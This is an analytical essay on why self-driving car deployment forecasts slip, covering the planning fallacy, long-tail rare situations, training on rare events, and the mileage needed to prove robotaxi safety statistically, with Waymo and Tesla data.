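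But this doesn't show that the executives were insincere, because the planning fallacy also predicts that outsiders will be less optimistic than the people doing the work. The students in the experiment predicted dates that were too early even though they had no investors to impress. Even a long run of missed deadlines is weak evidence of dishonesty. Buehler and colleagues found that students who finished late tended to blame temporary causes specific to that task, and an honest person who did the same could miss one deadline and still believe the next. Internal documents would be much better evidence of insincerity, such as a budget that assumed 2026 when the company had announced 2021.

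### Predictions of human-level AI

Researchers have also collected forecasts of human-level AI, meaning a machine with mental abilities comparable to a person's. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong turned each of those 95 into a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

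Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters most often predicted human-level AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 had a similar distribution. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise gave no visible advantage. They also found little support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

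A common explanation for the 16-to-25-year range is that it makes a researcher's work sound important but is too long for anyone to check the prediction during the researcher's career. Car executives mostly promised results within about five years, so their forecasts were easy to check. Incentives could explain this difference, because a company that needs money now gains little from a promise about 2040.

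The data have serious limits. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, describes a cleaned-up version with 65 predictions instead of 95. The group removed duplicates, survey results that had been counted as one person's prediction, and some entries that weren't about general AI. It also questioned how the predictions were coded. "Within 100 years" probably means much the same as "in about 100 years", but using the midpoint of the first range can put the two predictions 50 years apart.

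AI Impacts also found that, among predictions made since 2000, researchers working specifically on general AI gave a median date of 2033, against 2051 for other AI researchers. It found that anonymous surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, though only about half of the surveys showed the difference. We would expect this gap if people with exciting predictions are more likely to publish them.

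Neither version of the data can show that these forecasts are systematically too early. Most of the predicted dates were still in the future when Armstrong and Sotala wrote, and the 15 that had failed were too early by definition. The study is better evidence that experts disagree, often by fifty years or more, than that they are all biased in one direction.

### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg developed the outside view into a method called reference class forecasting. The forecaster first chooses a reference class, a set of past projects similar to the new one. The forecaster then looks at the results of those projects, including how much they varied, and places the new project within that range without trying to predict its particular problems. Flyvbjerg reports that rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast and roads 20.4% more, and that cost forecasts had not improved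 in 70 years. In 2004 the British government adopted the method for large transport projects.

*Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a simpler version, in which the forecaster compares predicted with actual results in a sample of past projects. For dates, this gives a slip multiplier, the actual wait divided by the predicted wait. Brin's forecast allowed a little over five years and the actual wait was about eight, so its multiplier is about 1.5. For the ten car forecasts that have come true or run past their dates, the median multiplier is at least about 2.

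In November 2026 Uber forecast that it would have 2,000 robotaxis by the end of 2027, about 13 and a half months later. Doubling the wait moves the date to early 2029. But we could also compare Uber's forecast with a narrower set of predictions:

| Reference class | Multiplier | Date for Uber's 2,000 robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's forecasts of which cities it would open next | 1 or less | End of 2027 or sooner |
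| All ten car forecasts | At least 2 | Early 2029 or later |
| Forecasts of very large services (Lyft's and Musk's two) | At least 3 | Spring 2030 or later |

The main objection to the method is that the answer depends on which reference class is chosen. Someone who trusts Uber will say its plan resembles Waymo's because it is a near-term expansion of existing services. A sceptic will say it resembles the large promises because it is about volume, and Waymo has predicted its volume much less accurately than its city launches. Calculation can't show which class is right, and each class contains very few cases.

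Defenders of reference-class forecasting acknowledge that choosing the class is difficult. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that a broad class gives better statistics but may include cases too different to compare, while a narrow one may have too few cases to cover what could happen. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls the choice "both art and science". Flyvbjerg accepts that it is harder for new technologies. Kahneman and Tversky suggested a partial solution, which is to compare percentage overruns. These can be comparable even between technologies with little in common, because they depend on how realistic planners are.

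Forecasters may also be tempted to adjust the estimate for whatever makes their own project special. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* advises against considering those features at all. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) allows adjustments, but warns that they can bring the optimism back unless objective evidence supports them. Yudkowsky's rule guards better against self-deception, but it would have excluded useful information about Waymo, which was better than its rivals at opening services on time.

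Even a well-chosen reference class may remove the bias without making predictions more accurate. When Buehler and colleagues had students write out how their usual habits would affect the computer assignment, 60% finished by the date they had predicted, compared with 29% of those who weren't asked to do this. But the average size of the error stayed the same, because more of the students predicted dates that were too late. Doubling the time in Uber's forecast may likewise correct for its optimism without helping us much to predict when the 2,000th car will arrive.

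## Why rare situations keep a working prototype off the road

Much of the delay in deploying driverless cars comes from the long tail, the very large number of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. One driver might go years without seeing a mattress on the motorway, a flooded underpass or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, but a fleet that drives millions of miles a week encounters such situations all the time.

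### What a good demonstration measures

A demonstration is a small sample of driving, so it consists mostly of common situations. If a prototype makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles on average, about 97% of 30-mile demonstration drives will have no such mistake. Making the car a hundred times safer would raise that figure to 99.97%, but a passenger on one drive couldn't notice the difference.

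Competition organisers can also leave out some rare situations on purpose. Dmitri Dolgov, who worked on Stanford's entry in the 2007 Urban Challenge and later became Waymo's chief technology officer, recalls in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dmitri Dolgov* that the competition had no pedestrians.

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a ride he took around Palo Alto in one of Google's self-driving cars in about 2014. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. The first driverless service for the public opened about six years later, and Karpathy says demonstrations no longer impress him.

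### The march of nines

Engineers often express reliability in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Karpathy told Patel that "every single nine is the same amount of work". By that estimate, if a product needs five nines, a prototype that works 90% of the time still has four-fifths of the work ahead of it, even though it looks nearly finished.

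Karpathy based this on his own experience. He estimated that Tesla got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in his five years there, and said he didn't know the exact number. That is 20 to 30 months per nine. He gave no measurements and didn't say whether the percentages referred to trips, junctions or something else. Handling 99% of junctions correctly is a much lower standard than completing 99% of trips correctly, because a car that meets it will still make a mistake on nearly two out of three trips that cross a hundred junctions.

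The time per nine can also vary even if the work is constant, since a company can hire more engineers or buy more computers. But the rule still helps correct forecasts that are too optimistic. Suppose a car took two years to improve from 90% to 99%. At two years per nine, it needs another eight years to reach 99.9999%, but a forecaster who thinks that only 1% of the job is left might expect it to be finished within months.

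### Situations that a car has never met

A simple model of the long tail can give much later deployment dates. In this model, the frequency of the kth most common type of driving situation is proportional to k^(−s). If s = 2, the second type is a quarter as common as the first, and the tenth is a hundredth as common. Engineers in the model fix each type perfectly the first time a car encounters it, and the car fails on every type it hasn't encountered. Its failure rate is then the share of driving that consists of types it hasn't encountered.

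We can work out roughly how this share falls after n encounters:

1. The car has probably met the types with a frequency well above 1/n, and has met few of those that are much rarer.
2. Ignoring constants, k^(−s) equals 1/n when k = n^(1/s). So the car knows roughly the n^(1/s) most common types.
3. The types ranked below K together make up a share of driving proportional to K^(−(s−1)).
4. Replacing K with n^(1/s) gives an unmet share proportional to n^(−(1−1/s)).

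For s = 2, the exponent is −1/2 and the unmet share is about 0.69/√n, so cutting that share tenfold takes a hundred times as much driving.

| Encounters | Types met | Share of driving in types never met |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 9 | 10% |
| 4,800 | 95 | 1% |
| 480,000 | 960 | 0.1% |
| 48 million | 9,600 | 0.01% |

The amount of driving needed depends heavily on s. A tenfold cut needs about 32 times as much driving if s = 3, but 1,000 times as much if s = 1.5 and a million times as much if s = 1.2. The right value for driving is hard to determine because it depends on how finely we divide driving into types.

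Some evidence suggests that power laws like this one describe driving. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits a related curve to recordings of human and automated drivers on several continents, and reports a good fit for both ordinary driving and rare dangerous events. But the curve describes how drivers behave, and the frequencies of different situations could follow a different curve.

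Suppose a company spent two years reaching 99% and now has to announce when it will reach 99.9% and 99.99%. Its forecast could be very different depending on which of the two models it uses.

| Assumption | Further years to 99.9% | Further years to 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| Two years per nine | 2 | 4 |
| Long tail (s = 2), total miles driven grow tenfold each year | 2 | 4 |
| Long tail (s = 2), total miles driven double each year | 6.6 | 13 |
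| Long tail (s = 2), same number of miles each year as before | 198 | About 20,000 |

The first two rows match, so Karpathy's rule is compatible with a long tail as long as the total distance driven grows exponentially. The forecast then depends on how long the company can sustain that growth.

Waymo had reached 100 million driverless miles by July 2025, according to the newsletter article *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, and it passed 220 million by the end of March 2026. At that pace, the total doubles about every seven or eight months and would grow a hundredfold in about four years. But Waymo's weekly rides grew slowly during 2026, which suggests that its total mileage has been growing more slowly since then.

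Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a similar argument without a power law. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles:

- One car has 100 types of surprise, and each turns up once in 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, engineers see each type about ten times, and with luck they fix them all.
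- The other car has 100,000 types, and each turns up once in 100 billion miles. A billion miles reveals only 1% of them. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

Both cars have the same failure rate when testing begins, so a forecaster who knew only that rate couldn't tell that one would be safe after a billion miles of testing and the other would hardly improve over the same distance. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing may never make a car safe enough if its tail of rare situations is like the second car's. He thinks a car must also be able to detect when a situation is new to it.

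A situation can be new even if everything in it is familiar. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a person touching a pole with a stop sign on it. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A car could have encountered thousands of people, poles and stop signs in training without learning this difference.

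### The curse of rarity

The model above is optimistic because it treats meeting a situation once as enough. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) that the systems inside the car have trouble learning from rare events even when engineers have recorded them, a problem they call the curse of rarity. They think the main problem is that dangerous events are rare and can involve countless combinations of weather, roads and behaviour, and that the shape of the tail is not essential.

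A neural network learns through small changes to its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates a parameter change from each one, and averages the changes. Most recorded driving contains almost no information about how to avoid a crash. The changes from these ordinary examples cancel out over the long run but not within a single batch, so they add noise. If one example in a million is useful for safety, a batch of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of containing one.

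Liu and Feng measure this noise by its variance, which is how much the average fluctuates from batch to batch. They prove that if a fraction p of the examples is safety-critical, the usual average has at least 1/p times the variance of one that ignores the suggestions from ordinary examples. For one-in-a-million events, the variance is at least a million times larger. Averaging over more examples reduces the variance in proportion, so engineers would need at least a million times as many examples to get equally precise suggestions.

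When an event is ten times rarer, the variance is ten times larger. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. Their proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average and that suggestions from critical examples are typically no larger than the others. They argue that the second assumption is approximately true early in training. The result explains why learning from rare events is hard, but it doesn't measure how much this difficulty has slowed any company down.

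The problem gets worse as the car improves, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from. Liu and Feng write that existing methods for correcting unbalanced data can usually handle ratios of common to rare examples of up to about 1,000 to 1, while in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to one. Rarity also slows testing, since engineers may have to drive hundreds of millions of miles before they see enough serious crashes to judge a car.

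One remedy is to train only on the dangerous moments, which someone must first identify. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, an earlier version of their argument, point out that the network needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn what worked as well as what failed. Mobileye's *Driving the long tail* describes the same dilution from a driving-system supplier's point of view. It proposes splitting the work into two tasks, automatically finding the kinds of scene in which the system fails and then concentrating training on them.

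Even targeted retraining may not work. In his essay on edge cases, Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that the cause has to do with end-to-end learning, in which a single network turns sensor data into a driving plan, because engineers can't easily tell which new examples would correct an unwanted behavior.

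### The San Francisco power cut

A power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. That Saturday its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting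 cars added to the congestion.

A surge in requests can quickly overwhelm the remote staff who help driverless cars. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises the number to 60, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the latest to ask will wait 15 minutes for an answer, even though the staff haven't slowed down and no car has made a mistake.

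A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others. Clearing such a jam could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system handles each car separately.

As the outage continued, city officials urged people to stay off the streets. Waymo paused its service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet with information about regional power cuts, so that cars would cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. The company didn't publish a count of the cars that got stuck, but the newsletter that reported its July mileage says there were hundreds.

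A dark traffic light is fairly ordinary, and the cars could usually handle one. It was rare for thousands of lights to go dark at once in a city full of driverless cars. Koopman, Kane and Black had warned in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019) about surprises that affect many cars at once, such as floods, Halloween costumes and the switch to summer time. A company may plan to fix each new problem after it first appears, before it can do much damage, but that plan fails if the problem appears across the fleet on the same afternoon.

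An earlier trial would probably have missed this problem. With a few dozen cars in the city, the staff could have answered every request, and the trial would have looked like a success. After the outage, Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quoted Koopman as saying that regulators should demand some proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could be a harder test because it might also damage the phone networks that the cars use to ask for help.

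### Models that generalise, and simulated rare events

The strongest reason to doubt these pessimistic calculations is that a car may be able to handle some situations it never met in training. People learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, as Liu and Feng note, and then cope with many things they never saw in a lesson. Patel raised this objection with Karpathy, suggesting that self-driving took so long largely because engineers had to build basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models already have. A model that understands gestures, for example, may respond correctly when someone waves the car down the road, even if it never trained on that exact scene. Karpathy wasn't convinced that these abilities come without extra work, and said that current models still have many gaps.

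If a car can generalise well enough to correctly handle nine out of ten types of situation it has never met, its failure rate is a tenth of that in the simple model. For s = 2, achieving the same reduction without generalisation would take a hundred times as much driving. But this gain comes only once, and the next tenfold cut still takes a hundred times as much driving unless the car also gets better at generalising as it gains experience.

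Waymo's expansion is good evidence that its cars generalise, because they can't have met everything unusual in the ten new cities before they started carrying passengers there. They also crossed most of San Francisco's dark junctions without getting stuck. But part of this success comes from the remote staff. Koopman thinks that robotaxis in general use will need such staff for a long time. He adds that this works only if the car can detect when it needs help, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

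Engineers can also create rare events instead of waiting for them. By September 2015 Google's project had driven over a million miles, but Waymo's *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road?* (2015) acknowledges that those miles couldn't cover everything that might happen, so a team invented strange situations and staged them on a test track. Simulators can produce far more of them, and some reproduce crashes at close to the real rate. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) reports 1.25 simulated crashes per 10,000 km at one roundabout, compared with 1.21 real ones.

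A newer approach uses self-play, in which one AI controls every car in simulated traffic and learns from the results. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, built a fast simulator that draws cars and pedestrians as plain boxes. They first used reinforcement learning to train a simple "teacher" that was given exact information about the road and the other vehicles. A larger "student" then drove from images and learned to copy what the teacher would have done in its position. Some of these positions resulted from the student's own mistakes, and such positions are scarce in recordings of good human drivers. Finally, the researchers adapted the student's vision to real camera images.

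They tested the result in HUGSIM, a separate simulator with realistic images. The table compares the result with a system that has the same design but learned from recordings of human driving. Higher scores are better.

| Difficulty of the scene | Learned from human driving | Learned by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.3 | 67.4 |
| Medium | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| Hard | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| Extreme | 32.5 | 21.6 |
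| Average | 35.7 | 38.5 |

Self-play raised the average, but nearly all of the gain came from medium scenes, and the score on extreme scenes fell by a third. The best alternative version of the system, which added a different kind of simulated data to the human driving data, averaged 38.1, only slightly below self-play. Rowe and colleagues also found that performance kept improving with more self-play, which is encouraging because simulated miles are cheap. But they measured all this in simulators and on recorded data, and an extreme scene in a benchmark isn't necessarily a rare one on the road.

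Simulation is most useful when engineers already know what to simulate. Self-play can produce odd behaviour by other drivers because the simulator includes them. It won't show how a city-wide power cut affects the cars unless someone has thought to include power cuts, remote assistants and the queue of requests for their help. Koopman, Kane and Black argue that simulation therefore doesn't reduce the number of road miles needed to discover rare events, although ordinary cars with human drivers can cover many of those miles. They also warn against correcting a car's faults until it passes a fixed set of simulated tests, because this removes only the faults those tests can find.

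It is also hard to know when to stop testing. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers still lack sound statistical answers to basic questions about testing on selected dangerous scenarios, such as how many scenarios are enough and how much risk remains afterwards. A developer can show that its car now passes 10,000 simulated emergencies, but it can't predict a launch date from that result without also knowing how many kinds of emergency the list leaves out.

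## How much driving it takes to prove a car is safe

A car can be safe long before anyone can show that it is. Suppose one driverless car kills people at half the rate of human drivers, and another at twice the rate. American roads have about one death per 100 million miles driven, so after a million miles the better car has a 99.5% chance of having killed nobody and the worse car has a 98% chance. Their records will almost certainly look the same, though one car is four times as dangerous. Telling them apart takes much more driving, and a forecaster who asks only when the car will be good enough leaves out the time needed for that driving.

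### The rule of three

We can calculate the most that a crash-free driving record can prove. Suppose every mile carries the same small risk of a crash, r, and crashes happen independently.

1. The chance of driving n miles without a crash is e^(−rn).
2. A clean record has only a 5% chance when e^(−rn) = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms, rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3.
4. So r = 3/n.

If a car's true crash rate were higher than 3/n per mile, it would have more than a 95% chance of crashing at least once in n miles. So after n miles with no crash, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower than this limit.

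*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to deaths. It used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Google's project had driven little more than a million miles at the time.

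If one death occurs during testing, the requirement rises to 435 million miles, and with two it rises to 578 million. Even then, the developer has shown only that its car is no worse than a human driver.

Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes more driving if the improvement is small. Let H be the number of deaths that human drivers would cause over the test distance. A car that is 20% safer would cause 0.8H deaths on average, but chance makes that number vary by about √(0.8H). To have an 80% chance of proving the improvement with 95% confidence, the gap of 0.2H must be about 2.5 times as large as this variation. H must then be about 125, which corresponds to about 11 billion miles of driving. The table gives the distance for other improvements.

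| True death rate compared with human drivers | Miles needed to show an improvement |
|---|---|
| 5% lower | More than 200 billion |
| 20% lower | About 11 billion |
| 80% lower | About 580 million |

Kalra and Paddock likewise found that demonstrating a car's safety would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. They concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a company releases its cars. But the largest figures apply to cars only slightly safer than human drivers. Showing that a car prevents most deaths takes about a twentieth of the distance needed to show a 20% improvement.

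### Tesla's clean but short record

Tesla's robotaxis drove 608,130 miles in Dallas without a safety monitor between 22 January and 18 October 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Even if they had no police-reported crashes, the rule of three would only put their crash rate below 4.9 per million miles. American vehicles have about 3.3 such crashes per million miles, according to the national figures in Waymo's *Safety Impact*. So driving that distance without such crashes could not show that Tesla's cars crash less often than other vehicles. EVwire (2026) does describe a collision in Dallas, in which another driver hit a parked robotaxi.

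Tesla's first safety report on these cars covers 3.1 million miles in six cities over the same period. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) gives the counts and Tesla's estimates for human drivers over the same distance. When a count is zero, dividing 3 by the matching human estimate gives the highest plausible rate for the cars, as a multiple of the human rate.

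| Outcome | Tesla's count | Estimate for human drivers | Highest rate still plausible, compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in which a robotaxi injured someone | 0 | 9.1 | 33% |
| Collisions that set off an airbag | 0 | 4.1 | 73% |
| Pedestrians or cyclists hit | 0 | 0.52 | 580% |

If Tesla's estimates for human drivers are right, this is evidence that its cars cause fewer injuries. It doesn't show whether they hit fewer pedestrians and cyclists, because average human drivers would also have a good chance of hitting none in 3.1 million miles. The record is even less adequate for comparing deaths, since human drivers would cause only about 0.03 over that distance.

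Tesla's injury count also uses a narrow definition, covering only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. It leaves out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and someone went to hospital. Including that crash would raise the 33% to 52%. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) notes that federal officials are also examining reports that the cars sped near schools. Nobody was hurt, so those incidents don't appear in these counts.

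In December Tesla claimed to have driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. According to UA.News' *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous miles*, the company didn't say whether this included supervised driving, so we can't add the figure to the record of driverless miles.

### Waymo's record on injuries

Waymo has driven far enough to support much firmer conclusions. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and includes injuries to anyone involved.

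| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag set off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts in the table were calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not for error in the figures for human drivers, so the real uncertainty is larger.

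Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published earlier versions of the comparison in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that after 7.1 million miles they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Waymo reports 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 82% fewer involving cyclists and 96% fewer at intersections. The overall reduction in injury crashes has barely changed while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold, so early luck can't explain it.

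Almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, which it has reduced by only 48%. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, helps to explain why. It found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, and better software can't fully prevent crashes that other drivers cause.

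### Why the record can't yet settle deaths

At the US rate that RAND used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately, and says it hasn't driven enough to detect a difference. Some, all or none of its three crashes in the most serious category could have been fatal. Even with no deaths, the rule of three would only put its death rate below 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is about the human rate.

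If Waymo's cars really prevent 80% of deaths, they will probably need to drive about 580 million miles to show it. They drove about 100 million in the first half of 2026, and at that pace they would reach 580 million around the end of 2027. The estimate is rough because the national death rate includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets.

The serious-injury figures make a lower death rate likely, but don't prove it. A car could be very good at avoiding ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that kills. Waymo also cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about known kinds of crash, but not about new faults that only driverless cars have.

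### Disputes over the human benchmark

All of these percentages depend on the human crash rate. That rate is hard to compare with the driverless one, partly because people leave more than half of their crashes unreported to the police, while driverless-car companies have had to report even slight contacts to the government. To make the comparison fairer, Teoh and colleagues read descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas.

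Their method requires judgement, and they say it will become impractical as the number of crashes grows. They also had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, because US law doesn't require companies to report mileage. They couldn't calculate crash rates for companies that keep their mileage private.

Small mistakes in choosing a benchmark can change the result a lot. By early 2026 Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, mostly with a safety monitor aboard. Fortune (2026) compared this with one crash every 229,000 miles for Tesla owners and one every 500,000 for Americans generally, and got ratios of about four and eight. But the second comparison mixes units, because Tesla's figure counts crashed vehicles while the national one counts crashes, and a collision between two cars is a single crash. Counted by vehicle, the national figure is about one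 per 300,000 miles, which reduces the ratio from eight to about five.

Even five may be too high. If only 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough for most people to report, about three would count, which is close to what we would expect from human drivers. But that percentage comes from older data, and in June 2025 the government dropped many minor incidents from its reporting rules. With so few crashes and such uncertain definitions, we can't tell from the Austin data whether Tesla was much worse than people or about the same.

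Waymo's benchmark has weaknesses too. It adjusts for where the cars drive but not for the time of day. It also includes all drivers, even drunk ones, though professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for a taxi. Waymo says it lacks public data for that comparison. If professional drivers had a third fewer injury crashes than average, Waymo's 82% reduction would fall to 73%. San Francisco also heavily influences the total, with over half of the expected injury crashes but 30% of the miles. Excluding San Francisco alone also lowers the reduction to 73%, and making both changes lowers it to about 60%.

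Another objection is that Waymo's cars drive many miles with no passenger. Hubbard reports that these miles made up 47.9% of its Californian mileage in the third quarter of 2026. A private car rarely travels empty, so a comparison per passenger trip would favour Waymo less. If the Californian share of empty miles applied everywhere, the reduction would be about 66% per mile with a rider aboard. These objections make the size of Waymo's advantage uncertain, but none comes close to removing it.

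### Old miles, new software and new cities

The rule of three assumes that every mile carries the same risk, but developers keep changing the software and where the cars drive. Waymo combines the data from all its releases because splitting it would leave too few crashes in each group, but this can hide a bad update. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes for a month, or about 17 million miles, the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 81%.

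Testing each release separately works for common outcomes. If a release stays on the road for two months at that pace, it covers about 34 million miles. Human drivers would have about seven crashes with serious injuries over that distance, so a much safer car could show a difference. But they would cause only about 0.4 deaths, so each release would be replaced long before anyone could measure its death rate.

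A safety record from one city may also be a poor guide to safety in another. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) treats this as a problem for insurers, who must price the risk when a car moves to unfamiliar conditions. Waymo's comparison covers five metropolitan areas, a third of the number the company now serves. It leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

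Waymo's Atlanta figures show how easily a small amount of data can mislead. The company reports a 100% reduction in serious injuries there, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 serious-injury crashes over that distance, and they would have none about 15% of the time. We have reason to expect a good result in Atlanta because of the figures from other cities, not because of the zero alone.

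### Why takeovers are a poor substitute for crashes

A company that still uses safety drivers has few crashes to count, so outsiders often count takeovers instead. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla's publicly available driver-assistance software needed a critical takeover about every 340 miles. We can't turn that figure into a crash rate without knowing what would have happened if the driver had waited.

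If one in 100 of those takeovers prevented a serious collision, the car would have one every 34,000 miles without a human to take over. If only one in 10,000 did, it would have one every 3.4 million miles. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports Tesla's estimate that the US average is one serious collision every 660,000 miles. The same number of takeovers could therefore come from a car that has serious collisions about 19 times as often as average or one that has them about a fifth as often.

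Trends in how often safety drivers take over can also mislead. A company can reduce takeovers by testing on easier roads or, more dangerously, by telling its drivers to intervene later. If it moves to harder streets to find new faults, takeovers rise even though the software hasn't become worse. Some drivers also get nervous and take over sooner than others.

Crash rates for supervised cars measure the car and the driver together, so they don't prove that the car is safe on its own. Tesla, for example, reports one serious collision every 6 million miles with its supervised system, based on 9.48 billion miles driven in a year.

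### The cost of waiting for proof

Demanding more proof also has a drawback, because people keep dying in ordinary crashes while developers collect it. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, makes the best-known version of this argument by comparing the release of cars that are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. According to Waymo's summary of the report, releasing the cars early prevents more harm.

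Suppose driverless cars could replace driving that now kills 1,000 people a year. Cars 10% safer than human drivers are ready now, and cars 90% safer will be ready in ten years. Releasing the first cars now would save 100 lives a year, or 1,000 lives by the time the better ones arrive.

The argument for early release is stronger if driving on public roads helps engineers improve the cars faster. If early release makes the better cars available five years sooner, it saves another 4,000 lives. Their earlier arrival could easily matter more than the safety of the first cars.

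But early release saves lives only if the first cars are safer, and demonstrating a 10% improvement would take about 50 billion miles of driving. If the cars were 10% more dangerous, early release would cause 1,000 more deaths. The benefit would also disappear if cheap rides increased the total distance driven by more than about 11%.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that a crash by an immature car could cause a public backlash that stops the industry. In the example, a backlash that delayed the better cars by 14 months would lead to about 1,050 additional deaths, more than the early release had prevented.

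The case for expanding is therefore much stronger for a company with Waymo's injury record than for one that expects a small improvement or has driven only a few million miles. Waymo didn't have that record when it opened its public service in Phoenix in 2020. It drove just 74,000 miles there without a human driver that year, according to figures that Teoh and colleagues cite. Even with no crashes, that distance would only have been enough to establish a crash rate below one per 25,000 miles.

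Waymo approves its software using other evidence, which it sets out in a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough to release. It also began on a small scale, which limited the harm if the argument was wrong. In 74,000 miles, even a car ten times as deadly as human drivers would have had less than a 1% chance of killing someone. Waymo took four years to reach 20.9 million driverless miles a year in Phoenix. It could launch a first service without statistical proof of safety, but the lack of proof gave it a good reason to expand slowly.

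## What a single serious failure does to a schedule

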